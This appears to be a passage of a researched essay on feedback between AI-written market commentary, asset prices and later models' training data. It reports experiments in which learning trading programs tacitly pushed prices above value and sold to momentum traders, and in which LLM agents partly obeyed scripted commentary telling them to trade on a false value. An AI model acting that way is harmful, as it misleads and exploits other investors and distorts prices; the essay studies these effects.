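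In the model in *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing?* (Arnold and Brunner, 2012), some speculators learn good news before everyone else. The price then jumps by 1/(1 − *b*) times the value of the news, where *b* is the number of shares that trend-followers buy per dollar of recent price rise, divided by the number that other investors sell per dollar of overpricing. If *b* is 0.3, the $2 contract adds $2.86 to the instrument maker's share price, and if *b* is 0.6, it adds $5.

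A loop with no correction would reach the same total, but here the price gets there in a single jump because the speculators anticipate the later buying. The price stays too high because those who sell to the trend-followers are betting against a share whose final payoff is still uncertain, and they want a reward for that risk. Without the speculators, the shares in this model would rise by exactly $2.

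The result depends heavily on timing, though. Arnold and Brunner added one more trading date before the payoff and had trend-followers react only to the latest price rise. Speculators could now sell to the trend-followers and buy the shares back later at no risk, so they held the price at exactly the right level. The market *without* speculators overshot instead, and its price followed a damped swing, as in the model above with *λ* equal to 1. With *b* at 0.3, a $1 piece of news would put the price $1 above its starting level, then $1.30, $1.09 and $0.94 above it, before the gain eventually settled at $1.

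Real markets have no final trading date, so neither version settles whether the feedback grows or dies out. That depends on whether a speculator can safely close her position once the readers have bought. If she can, she has a strong incentive to sell to them early and hold the price down.

Some recent simulations have replaced the human speculators with software that learns by trial and error. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), a paper for the European Central Bank's annual forum, describes experiments by Goldstein, Winston Dou and Yan Ji. Unlike a language model, each program keeps a table of the profit it expects from every action in every situation, and updates it as it trades. A basic version learned to trade less aggressively on its information, which raised profits for all the programs and made prices less informative. A version that could also plan ahead learned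 something closer to the De Long strategy. When fundamental value rose, the programs together pushed the price above it and then sold at the expense of momentum traders, without ever communicating.

Dou (2026), in the abstract of a talk on *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, reports that the planning programs converge on these destabilising strategies when feedback trading is strong. A few people buying after reading a summary wouldn't be worth exploiting. Goldstein argues that external validity is less of a concern than in experiments on people, because software doesn't know whether it is in a laboratory. That is true of the software, but the experiment also simulates the trend-followers, and real ones might learn after losing money a few times.

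Aldridge (2026) reaches an even more pessimistic conclusion in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, a theoretical paper about cryptocurrency-style exchanges where a formula sets the price. In its model, some traders always follow the last price move, and others can choose to ride along, bet against the move or stay out. Riders earn the price move they expect the herd to cause, minus a fee. Traders who bet against the herd would lose the amount of that move and also pay the fee, so no profit-seeking trader does it, and the traders with a choice tend to either all ride or all stay out. Dealers who earn a spread on each trade do trade against the herd, but they all leave at once when there are too many riders, and they return only after the number of riders has fallen well below that point.

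Betting against the herd loses money in this model partly because the price has no fundamental value to return to. That may also be true of some cryptocurrencies. But a company's profits give a trader who sells at $55.79 and waits for $52 a reason to expect a gain.

### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

Machine-learning researchers call a prediction that changes what it predicts a "performative prediction." In a 2020 paper of that name, Perdomo and colleagues asked what happens if a developer keeps retraining a model on outcomes that its own predictions have influenced.

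Suppose a stock would return 1% over the next week if nobody published a forecast, and each percentage point of forecast return attracts enough buyers to add 0.4 points to the actual return. A forecast of 1% then produces a return of 1.4%. The developer sees that the forecast was too low and retrains the model. It now forecasts 1.4%, and the return is 1.56%. With further retraining, the forecast and the return both settle at 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.67%. If each point of forecast added a full point or more to the return, they would never settle. Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this result: repeated retraining converges if the data's response to the model is weaker than a threshold that depends on how the developer scores errors.

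Once the process has settled, the forecast is right on average, even though readers cause two-fifths of the return. A good short-term record therefore can't show that a forecaster is only describing the market. A longer record might reveal the readers' effect, if the 0.67 points they add disappear over the following month.

Meng and Chen (2026) combine this idea with correlated trading in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*. Their measure of the strength of the feedback is

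*r* = (share of investors using AI × similarity of their signals × feedback from prices to fundamentals) / price impact

and losses in a crash grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *r*). From regulatory filings they estimate 0.70 for AI use, 0.60 for similarity and 0.28 for feedback. They put *r* between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18% to 54% larger. Their model also has a ratchet. Investors who rely on AI gradually lose the skill to judge companies themselves, so a market that has drifted into relying on similar models can't easily drift back.

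A specific figure for the damage is attractive, but several steps behind this one are weak:

- **Price impact is on the wrong side of the fraction.** Meng and Chen define it as the inverse of market depth, so a lower number means that orders move the price less. In their model it falls as AI use grows, and they describe this as an erosion of depth, when by their own definition the market has become deeper. In the loop described above, a lower impact weakens the feedback, but dividing by it makes *r* larger. This is also the step that makes risk accelerate as more investors use AI.
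- **The feedback estimate could reflect something else.** It comes from how long gaps between price and fundamental value last. Gaps also last when value traders are slow. In the small model above with no feedback at all, a correction rate of 0.72 would leave 28% of each gap in place for the next round, which gives the same 0.28. Meng and Chen acknowledge that a causal estimate would need some outside event that disrupted AI predictions.
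- **The evidence on AI use is mostly evidence of similar portfolios.** Their similarity score for large investment managers rose from 0.089 before late 2016 to 0.100 between then and the end of 2022, and the overlap in top-ten holdings rose from 38% to 52%. But a few technology companies became a much larger part of the stock market in those years, which would have made portfolios more alike anyway. The period also ends a month after ChatGPT came out, so it contains almost no AI commentary in the sense used here.
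- **The crash figures can't test the model.** For episodes from 2005 to 2024, the daily returns are real, but the model itself generated the minute-by-minute numbers.

One piece of evidence does favour their account. Returns became more spread out in stressful quarters among institutions that didn't disclose AI use (the variance ratio was 1.41), but not among those that did (1.08). This would be expected if the AI users make similar mistakes in all conditions. However, the data are quarterly and include few stressful quarters. The 18% to 54% range is best read as the formula's output for these inputs, not as a measurement.

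### Markets made up entirely of language models

A more direct test for feedback is to put language models in a market and let their trades set the price. Two groups did this with nearly identical experiments, adapted from a design economists have used since 1988 because it reliably produces bubbles among people. Every trader starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earns 5% a round, each share pays 0.4 or 1.0 a round with equal chances, and the organisers buy back all the shares for 14 each at the end. The average payment of 0.7 is a 5% return on 14, the same as cash earns, so a share is worth 14 throughout and any other price is a mispricing.

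In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran the market for 30 rounds with 20 copies of one model, and also ran 19 markets with people. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) tested fourteen models over 20 rounds, after three practice rounds. The table shows the typical distance between the price and 14 (the root-mean-square error) for some of the markets.

| Traders | Henning and colleagues | Ouyang and Sui |
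|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | – | 10.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | – | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | – | 7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | – | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | – | 0.03 |

Every AI market was closer to fundamental value than the human average, which was wrong by more than the asset was worth. Otherwise, the two studies don't agree well. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet priced the asset almost perfectly in one and made errors about six times as large in the other. The studies differed in the number of rounds, the practice period and the wording of the prompts, any of which could explain the gap. A model's tendency to produce bubbles is therefore not fixed. Newer versions often did better, as with Llama and Gemini, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse than Claude 3.5.

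Ouyang and Sui's markets are useful for claim 5 because they contain the full feedback loop between commentary and prices. In each round, every agent received the recent prices, wrote notes to itself about its plans and what it had learned, forecast future prices and placed orders. The orders set the next price, which the agents saw before writing their next notes. The agents extrapolated from recent returns, so a recent return of 10% raised their forecast of the two-round return by about 4 percentage points and of the ten-round return by about 6. Agents with higher forecasts were more likely to buy, and when buy orders exceeded sell orders, the price usually rose in the next round.

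Another habit worked against the loop. The agents were more likely to sell after their shares had gained value, a human tendency called the disposition effect. This selling holds prices down in a rally.

The agents' notes also describe something like the De Long strategy. Ouyang and Sui had another model score the notes for twenty kinds of reasoning. When the price was above 14, the agents wrote much more about momentum and about buying an overpriced share to sell it to somebody else. The prompt had told them the share was worth exactly 14, so ignorance of its value doesn't explain the bubbles.

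Changing the text of the agents' prompts was enough to change the bubbles. The average price seems to have been about 17 in ordinary markets. Encouraging every agent to chase momentum raised it to 22.3, and telling them to focus on fundamentals lowered it to 15.4. Encouraging them to fear losses brought it almost exactly to 14. In the small model, the momentum instruction raises the gain and the fundamentals instruction raises the correction rate.

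Markets that mix different models are probably closer to reality. Henning and colleagues ran a market with six models three times. Prices stayed near 14 in two runs and formed a visible bubble in the third. In some of Ouyang and Sui's pairings, adding a sensible model to a market with a bubble-prone one reduced the mispricing. In others, the price was about as wrong as with the bubble-prone model alone.

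Neither experiment included public commentary. *TwinMarket*, a 2025 simulation by Yang and colleagues, comes closer because its language-model traders also read and write posts on an artificial social network. It too produced bubbles and slumps. But all of these markets are small and closed, with no well-funded outside professional to notice that a share worth 14 is selling for 20.

### When every trader reads the same commentary

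Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested commentary more directly in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. Their three-part study shows how the same similarity between models can help or harm a market.

In the first part, seven models each responded to 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between price and fundamental value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' opinions. For each model, the researchers worked out how much of its trading the gap explained and examined the remainder. The remainders were more strongly correlated between more capable models. A pair's average score on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning explained most of the variation in correlation between pairs. Whether two models came from the same company made no detectable difference.

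A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021. Averaging over more models would never bring the variance below 0.010, so any number of them would be equivalent to at most about two independent traders.

The remainder isn't necessarily a mistake, since it includes sensible reactions to the trend and the analysts. Weak models may look less alike simply because their answers are erratic. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so the statistical tests overstate how certain the link with capability is. The 0.010 and 0.021 are variances of trading decisions, not prices.

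The second part placed copies of one model in a simulated market alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The fundamental value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to 90 after another third. For all three models tested, prices followed the fundamental value more closely as the share of AI traders rose. With only AI traders, the average error was 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models that traded more strongly against the gap between price and value had smaller errors. Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three, did worst because it was the most cautious. In this market the models raised *λ*, and their similarity helped keep prices close to the fundamental value.

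They could do so because the prompt in every round included a noisy estimate of the fundamental value, whereas an investor who asks why a stock jumped has no such estimate.

In the third part, every agent also received eight pieces of market commentary per round. When the comments were generic and mixed, such as a remark that the company had beaten its earnings forecast, the models still tracked value better than random traders, and every order they placed pushed the price the right way. In the other condition, all eight comments claimed that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. With only AI traders, the average error was then five to seven times that of a market of random traders. Gemini's orders pushed the price the right way 68% of the time, Haiku's 54% and Sonnet's 42%.

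This is good evidence for claims 3 and 4 in one situation. When every trader reads the same false commentary, adding more traders makes the price worse. But the commentary was unusually forceful. It was unanimous, lasted the whole experiment, and included an instruction. An agent that obeyed would have aimed for a price at least a fifth too low, so the result may show obedience as much as bad judgement. The researchers also ran each condition only three times.

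The experiment doesn't test claim 5, because the researchers scripted the commentary in advance and it didn't react when the price collapsed or recovered. In the small model, such commentary shifts the value traders aim for but doesn't change the gain. Testing the loop would require another model to write comments based on each round's prices, with no instructions to mislead, and a comparison with comments that ignored the prices. Most of the software for this test already exists.

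### What false headlines have done to real prices

Three well-documented accidents show how real markets react to false news. In September 2008, a six-year-old article about the 2002 bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company appeared in a list of popular stories on a Florida newspaper's website. Google's news software treated it as new because the page carried no clear date. An employee of an investment newsletter then found it and sent a summary to traders' Bloomberg terminals. The company's shares fell by as much as 76% within minutes, before Nasdaq halted trading.

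The shares rebounded once the mistake was known, but closed 11% down. Carvalho, Klagge and Moench estimated in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (2011) that the price returned to normal only on the seventh day. Of the three cases, this is the closest to the worry about AI commentary, because software passed on stale text and each step made it look more credible. The falling price may also have made the story easier to believe, although nobody has measured that.

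In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US shares lost about 1% of their value and recovered within minutes of the denial.

On 7 April 2025, with markets already falling because of new US tariffs, posts on X claimed that the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett had said the president was considering a 90-day pause. The claim seems to have come from a misreading of a television interview. The television channel CNBC repeated it on screen and Reuters passed it on. The S&P 500 swung from a loss of 4.7% to a gain of 3.4%, and fell back when the White House called the report fake. CNBC explained that it had broadcast the unconfirmed line while chasing the market's moves. This is claim 5 in a human newsroom, with a price jump creating demand for an explanation and the explanation then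 adding to the jump. (Two days later the president did announce a 90-day pause, and the index rose by 9.5%.)

In all three cases the price moved almost at once and mostly came back as soon as somebody denied the story. In the small model, a denial makes *λ* very large for a few minutes. This is reassuring about false facts, but a slanted recap doesn't contain a fact that anyone can deny. If a summary reports that the instrument maker is up 11% in two days on strong demand and that analysts are positive, every word may be true. The correction then has to come from people who have worked out that the shares are worth $52, and working that out takes longer than issuing a denial.

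### Looking for the loop in ordinary prices

If commentary were feeding on itself across the whole market, the effect should be visible in the order of price moves, but volatility is the wrong measure to check. Aldridge proves that a market where traders follow the last move and one where they oppose it equally strongly can have identical volatility, trading volume and frequency of large losses. But when the feedback is as large as the typical news, a run of falling prices lasts 6.3 periods on average if traders follow the last move, and 1.2 if they oppose it.

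The simplest statistic that detects this is the autocorrelation of price changes, which is the correlation between one change and the next. In the small model it equals *g* − *λ*/2 if fundamental value is constant. A gain of 0.3 with *λ* at 0.1 would give an autocorrelation of 0.25, which any fund could easily detect. Actual stocks show no such pattern over a week (if anything, they reverse slightly). So the net gain, averaged over all stocks and all kinds of trader, is probably close to zero at that horizon.

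The average could still hide a strong loop in a few stocks or on a few days. Small effects also take a lot of data to detect. If the feedback is a tenth of the size of typical news, Aldridge's test needs up to 2,700 observations to identify the feedback's direction correctly 95% of the time, and no test could do so with fewer than about 80. Collecting 2,700 daily observations would take almost eleven years, and the models would change many times in that period. Minute-by-minute prices would take only seven trading days to collect, but they jump back and forth between what buyers pay and what sellers receive, which looks like negative feedback.

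A positive result would also not show that commentary was the cause, since trend-following funds produce the same pattern. To attribute the pattern to commentary, a researcher would need to know when the commentary was missing or different, as in the outage studies.

Speculators make the loop even harder to find. If commentary predictably raised prices the day after a jump, professionals would buy on the day of the jump, and the next day's rise would disappear from the data. The whole overshoot would come in the first move, as in the De Long model, followed by a slow decline. So the absence of a day-to-day trend is evidence against the loop only if professionals aren't already exploiting it. Evidence for a loop they do exploit would be a reversal over days or weeks after heavy buying by people who use AI, and He found such a reversal after retail sales but not after purchases.

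## How AI commentary gets back into models

Even if the price loop is weak, the commentary stays online after the trading is over, and developers may collect it to train later models (claim 6). This matters only if language models write or summarise a notable share of what people publish about markets (claim 1).

The Stochastic Parrot, a site run by AI models, published *The same 3.7% AI selloff, and the causes the desks gave* (2026) less than seven hours after US markets closed on Friday 20 November. In it, one of those models, GLM-5.3, compared how 14 news outlets had explained that day's fall in share prices. The page's code allows search engines to index it, and its buttons open ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok with a ready-made request to read the article. The article is fairly careful and points out that the outlets disagreed about the cause, but it could reach a model in the same ways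 as a trend-following recap: through an assistant's search, a web crawl, or a licensed feed or forum.

### Retrieval, within minutes or days

An assistant can retrieve the note as soon as a search engine has indexed it, which may take minutes for a busy news site and days for an obscure one. Readers who use the buttons avoid this wait because they send the address directly to the assistant.

Several things could still keep the note out of the assistant's answer. The site's owner could use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away, though compliance is voluntary. The search engine might rank the note below the few results that the assistant opens. The model might also read it and rely on Reuters instead. The assistant can find notes published after the model's training cutoff, but the effect is brief because a question asked a month later will bring up other pages.

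### A web crawl, within months or years

Many training corpora start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the public web that goes back to 2008. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, give a useful picture of its scale. A typical crawl lasts about two weeks and captures 2.74 billion pages on average, of which 1.59 billion contain a reasonable amount of text. Developers then turn the raw archive into a corpus, roughly as follows:

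1. A crawler visits the page. The note drops out here if the site blocks crawlers, or if the crawler doesn't get to it that month.
2. Software extracts the main text and throws away menus and adverts. Very short pages usually go too.
3. Filters remove unwanted languages, spam and junk. Some are simple rules, and others are small models trained to recognise good writing.
4. Deduplication removes copies and near-copies.
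5. The developer may run an AI-text detector and delete whatever it flags.
6. The developer sets a cutoff date, and anything published later has to wait for the next model.

The Pew Research Center, describing its own use of Common Crawl, notes that sites with paywalls or logins are probably underrepresented. Much of the best financial journalism is behind a paywall, while automatic market recaps are mostly free because their owners want the traffic. Paywalls and blocks on crawlers protect publishers, but they probably also increase the recaps' share of the market news in the crawl.

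Deduplication can miss recaps that report the same information, because the usual method compares wording. Software cuts each document into overlapping sequences of, say, five words, and divides the number of sequences that two documents share by the number that appear in either. Developers often treat a pair as duplicates if the result is above about 0.7 or 0.8. A 100-word recap has 96 such sequences. If a second recap changes two words in different places, ten sequences change and 86 remain in common, so the similarity is 86/106, or 0.81, and one of the two is removed. If it changes six words in different places, such as the company's name and a few prices, the similarity is 66/126, or 0.52, and both stay. A language model that rewrites one wire story for fifty websites changes far more than six words, so the corpus could end up with fifty documents that contain only as much information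 as one.

Meta's 2024 technical report on its Llama 3 models describes this method and a stricter one, which deleted any line that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. The stricter method would remove the disclaimer at the foot of every recap but leave the recap itself.

Filters change the proportion of AI text only if they treat it differently from human text. Suppose 24% of crawled pages contain AI text. If filters keep half of each kind, the proportion stays at 24%. If AI pages are half as likely as human ones to survive, the proportion falls to about 14%, and if they are twice as likely, it rises to 39%. Either could happen, because quality filters should catch empty, repetitive pages, but AI recaps have good grammar and tidy structure, which many filters favor.

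#### The delay, and what developers disclose

The delay between a page's publication and its appearance in a model is mostly the time between the model's training cutoff and its release. Llama 3.3 70B came out in December 2024 with training data that ended in December 2023. The version of GPT-4o that most researchers have studied came out in August 2024, ten months after its cutoff. At that pace, a note from November 2026 would start to influence models in late 2027. It could keep influencing them for years, because the archive keeps old crawls and developers reuse them.

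A cutoff date is also the clearest information developers disclose about their use of text from after 2022. A model with a cutoff in late 2023 was almost certainly trained on about a year of web text published after ChatGPT's release. The date doesn't show how much of that text was written by AI or how much of it the developer removed. Outsiders generally can't check either, because developers describe their data in broad categories. *Large Language Models* (2024), a methods paper for economists, treats a model's training data as an unknown that researchers have to plan around.

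### Licensed news and forums

Developers license some of the text they use. In 2024 OpenAI signed agreements with the *Financial Times* and with News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, and Reddit sold Google and OpenAI access to its posts. How soon licensed text affects a model's answers depends on the contract and on how the developer uses the text. An assistant could quote a licensed article the day it is published, but the article might take a year to affect the model's weights.

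The Stochastic Parrot's note would get into these feeds only if someone passed it on. Someone could paste it into a Reddit thread, where a moderator might delete it, or a journalist could repeat a line from it. AI text can also enter less visibly, inside a quotation. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) describes an article in a Californian newspaper that the study's software classified as human-written, but that contained a quotation about a school grant that looked AI-generated. The reporter may not have known, and a detector that judges whole articles would probably miss the quotation.

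Company press releases are the most likely source of AI text in financial feeds, since news sites often republish them word for word. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimated how much of this text companies write with AI help. It used writing from 2021 as a baseline to estimate the proportion of AI writing in each later month's batch, without judging individual documents. *Future of AI Models* (Satharasi and Iyengar, 2025) cites the result as 24% of corporate press releases. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information* (2025) reports that companies took up AI writing rapidly after ChatGPT's release, and that use then levelled off.

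The concern about feedback applies less clearly to press releases, which were upbeat long before AI. AI help may make different companies' releases sound more alike, but it probably adds little to their optimism.

### How much AI text there is

Estimates of how much of the web is written by AI range from a tenth to three-quarters, almost entirely because they count different things. The best-known figure comes from Law (2025), *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)*, which reported that 74.2% of new English-language pages in April 2025 contained AI-generated text. The figure is easy to misread because it includes any page where the detector attributed a noticeable part of the text to AI. Only 2.5% of the pages were wholly AI-written. The sample had 900,000 pages, one from each website. Law works for Ahrefs, a search-marketing firm that was about to launch the detector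 used in the study.

Law also sorted the mixed pages into bands, such as 11% to 40% AI. Taking the middle of each band puts AI's share of the average page between a quarter and a third. (This is a range because it isn't clear whether the band percentages refer to all the pages or only to the mixed ones.) That is well below 74%, but the 74% figure is the one that gets repeated. Satharasi and Iyengar cite it in their opening lines. Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, calls it "a projected figure", although Law measured it, and uses it to help set the speed at which AI text spreads in a mathematical model.

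*AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (Axios, 2026) reports a different kind of estimate by Graphite, another marketing firm, which sampled 55,400 English-language articles and lists from Common Crawl and ran them through three AI detectors. Graphite estimated that the share of new articles that are primarily AI-generated has stayed at about half since early 2025.

Training corpora contain old pages as well as new ones, so AI's share of everything in a crawl is the more relevant figure for claim 6. Visokay and colleagues estimate from 5.1 million pages in 71 crawls that about 24% of pages in August 2026, across all languages, contained text AI had written or edited. They estimate that this share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026),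 by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, found signs of AI authorship in 10% of English-language pages in July 2026 and in more than a third of those published since ChatGPT came out.

| Source | What was sampled | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | New English pages, one per site, April 2025 | Any AI text | 74.2% |
| Law | The same pages | Nothing but AI text | 2.5% |
| Axios | New English articles, early 2025 to March 2026 | Mostly AI text | About half |
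| Visokay and colleagues | All crawled pages, August 2026 | Written or edited by AI | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | Written or edited by AI | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | Significant signs of AI authorship | 10% |
| Russell and colleagues | US newspaper articles, summer 2025 | Partly or wholly AI-written | 9.1% |
| Satharasi and Iyengar | Corporate press releases | AI-assisted | 24% |

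None of these estimates is for market commentary, so the support for claim 1 has to come from related kinds of text. Russell and colleagues found AI text in 1.7% of articles at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and in 9.3% at smaller ones. At *The Wall Street Journal*, they found it in 0.7% of news articles and 5% of opinion pieces, many of them by guest authors. Hirshleifer and colleagues' figures of 7% on WallStreetBets and about 3% on Seeking Alpha after its ban fall in the same range.

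Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many other well-connected sites link to them. In the most central group, which includes Wikimedia and the *Financial Times*, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% in the least central group. The share was 29.5% on .com sites and 5.8% on government sites. Free stock-recap sites are usually little-known .com sites, so they belong to the categories with the most AI text. AI therefore probably writes a notable share of free market commentary and much less of what the large financial papers publish.

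Readers generally can't tell AI-written articles from human-written ones. Russell and colleagues checked 200 newspaper articles that their detector had flagged for AI use, and only seven disclosed it. They also fact-checked 100 articles that the detector classified as AI-written and 100 that it classified as human-written. They found at least one invented claim, such as a made-up quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41% of the AI articles and 5% of the human ones.

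### How far to trust a detector

All of these figures depend on software that estimates whether AI wrote a text, and its flags are less reliable when AI text is rare. Suppose that 10% of pages are AI-written, and that a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of human-written pages. Out of 1,000 pages, it would flag 95 of the 100 AI-written pages and 18 of the 900 human-written ones, so 84% of its 113 flags would be right. If only 1% of pages were AI-written, about a third of its flags would be right.

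Someone who knows both error rates can correct the total, even without knowing which flags are wrong:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this is (0.113 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02), which gives back the 10%. The error rates are hard to know. Graphite's *Five Percent* tested its three detectors on 15,700 articles published before ChatGPT, and they wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8%. Visokay and colleagues set a free detector called Open Pangram to wrongly flag 1% of the human texts in a standard test. It flagged 4.5% of real English-only pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular websites, perhaps because the software reacted to page templates.

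Detectors also disagree about individual texts. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) ran two of them on 2,909 English articles created in August 2024. One flagged 156 and the other 96, but only 45 articles were flagged by both. Among older articles, which people had presumably written, the two detectors wrongly flagged 39 and 31, with none in common. A text flagged by two very different detectors is therefore probably AI-written, but counting only such texts will miss many other AI-written ones.

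Both studies of English-language pages sampled Common Crawl and relied mainly on Open Pangram, but the correction doesn't explain the gap between their results. Bestvater and colleagues report that 10% of pages were flagged, without a correction. Their detector setting flagged about 1% of .com pages in early 2021, so false alarms can't have added much. In Visokay's tests, the detector caught about 72.5% of English texts that were entirely AI-written. Correcting for both rates raises the 10% to 12.6%. To reach the other study's 32.8%, the detector would have had to miss more than 70% of AI pages.

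That is possible, because a detector set to raise fewer false alarms also catches less AI writing, and lightly edited pages are the hardest to catch. Visokay and colleagues also excluded pages with under 500 characters of text, which may have contained less AI writing. Their method is more thorough, but it relies on laboratory tests to estimate how much the detectors miss on real websites. The true share of English pages is probably between a tenth and a third.

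The same errors limit what a developer can remove. If Visokay's figures are right, deleting every English-only page that Open Pangram flags would still leave a corpus with AI text in about 12% of its pages, and would also delete 4.5% of the human ones. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, suggest scoring whole batches of documents instead. They had to adjust their method for naturally repetitive human writing, such as legal and clinical text, and daily price reports are also repetitive, whether a person or a model writes them.

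### Market text does reach the weights

Language models can memorize a lot of past market data. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o for the closing level of the S&P 500 on each of 8,488 trading days between January 1990 and September 2023, with no other information. Its average error was 0.61%. For days after its October 2023 cutoff, the average error was 16.87%, and it declined to answer about one time in six.

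The researchers also gave the model a single day's front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal*, about nine at a time and without dates, and asked when they had appeared. It named the right month and year for 90.4% of days before the cutoff and 20.7% of days after it. It named the exact date for 47% of the earlier days.

Instructing GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 did not stop it from drawing on later information. When researchers gave it this instruction and asked it to forecast whether economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%, it was right 98% of the time for quarters between 2010 and its actual training cutoff. For quarters after that cutoff, it was right 40% of the time.

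This proves that financial information from the training corpus ends up in the weights in some detail, but not that commentary does, let alone AI-written commentary. Index levels appear in price tables and data files, so the model could have learned them without reading any commentary. The headline test is also weaker than it looks, because a model that knows when Lehman Brothers failed can date a front page about it without having seen that page.

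In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan, who also retrained Qwen3-32B, gave Llama 3.3 70B only a company's name and ticker symbol and a date, and asked whether the shares rose or fell that day. In July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. For Kodak, the model put the probability of "up" at about 99.99%. The model's tendency to commit to an answer fell almost to zero for dates after its December 2023 training cutoff.

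The researchers point out that a corpus contains later coverage and analysts' commentary alongside the original news, so a model learns about an event together with what the market did next. This pattern would make recaps of the surgical instrument maker's rally look like predictions of it. However, the researchers inferred the pattern from the answers and did not trace the Kodak result to particular documents.

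A bigger limitation is that both models' training data ends in late 2023, when AI text was still scarce. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it made up 7% of .com pages in early 2024, less than a quarter of the share in August 2026. Almost all the market history in these tests also predates ChatGPT, so the models learned it from text written by people. A model with a 2026 cutoff is trained on a web with much more AI text, and could have absorbed far more AI commentary than GPT-4o did.

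It would be fairly easy to design a direct test of whether AI commentary reaches training data. AI articles contain many invented quotations and statistics. If a later model, with web search switched off, repeated an invented detail that appears in only one set of recaps, those recaps must have reached its training data. Researchers could also plant harmless invented phrases in AI-written notes and check a year later whether new models repeat them.

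### What assistants find when they search

Retrieval doesn't need any of this, so it is the faster route, but studies of how much AI text it brings in seem to contradict each other. According to TechRadar's *The internet is now mostly written by machines, study finds*, an earlier Graphite study found that most AI-generated articles don't appear in Google's results or ChatGPT's answers. Brafton's *The consequences of AI generated content on SEO performance just got clearer* describes an Ahrefs study of 600,000 pages that ranked in the top 20 for 100,000 randomly chosen searches. Of these pages, 81.9% mixed AI and human text, and a page's share of AI text had almost no correlation with its position (0.011).

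Both results can be right because Graphite counted articles that were mainly AI-written, while Ahrefs counted pages with any AI text. Search engines seem to filter out much mass-produced material but don't penalise a page because its author used AI. An assistant that searches the web will therefore read plenty of text written with some AI help and less written entirely by AI. Ahrefs looked only at pages that already ranked in the top 20, so the tiny correlation can't show how many AI pages never ranked that high.

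Random searches are also a poor guide to the results for questions about a stock that jumped this morning. Most searches can return pages from many years, but a question about today's news has only today's pages. For Apple, those still include articles by dozens of reporters. For a small maker of surgical instruments, they might be the company's press release, two automatic recaps and a forum thread. Even a search engine that ranks AI articles low can return them when there is nothing else.

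A retrieved page also has far more influence than a page in a training corpus. A note that passes every filter is one of more than a billion documents in a single crawl, and it barely changes the model's weights. The same note might be one of ten search results that an assistant reads as it writes its answer. In Hu and Zhao's experiment, a single fake rating in the input sometimes changed a model's answer.

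## What training on recycled commentary does to later models

Claim 7 is that training on AI commentary makes later models more trend-following, or more alike. If most of the text about the surgical instrument maker that a new model trains on in 2028 is old AI recaps, the model might never learn about the one analyst who thought the hospital contract would lose money. This loss of unusual material is the core of model collapse. The model might also repeat a mistake from a recap, such as a wrong date for the contract, or pick up the recaps' tendency to turn bullish after a rise. Researchers and journalists have called all three problems "model collapse", but they have different causes, and preventing the loss of unusual material doesn't necessarily prevent the other two.

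### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

The simplest example of collapse involves no language. Suppose investors' opinions of what the instrument maker's shares are worth follow a bell curve centred on $52, with a standard deviation of $5. The "model" is only two numbers, the average opinion and the variance, which is the standard deviation squared. Each generation works like this:

1. Collect 100 opinions and calculate their average and variance.
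2. Draw 100 new opinions from a bell curve with that average and variance.
3. Throw the old opinions away and return to step 1 with the new ones.

Each round loses a little variance. Any 100 opinions are slightly closer to their own average than to the true centre, so the variance measured from them is too small. The shortfall averages 1/*n* for *n* opinions, or 1% for 100. The next generation starts from the narrower curve and loses another 1%. After 50 generations the expected variance is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, of the original.

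The loss of variance affects extreme opinions most. At the start, 2.3% of investors think the shares are worth less than $42. If the variance fell to 60% of its original value and the average stayed at $52, only 0.5% would. The average also drifts, because each generation inherits the previous one's sampling error and adds its own. After 50 generations it is typically about $3 away from $52.

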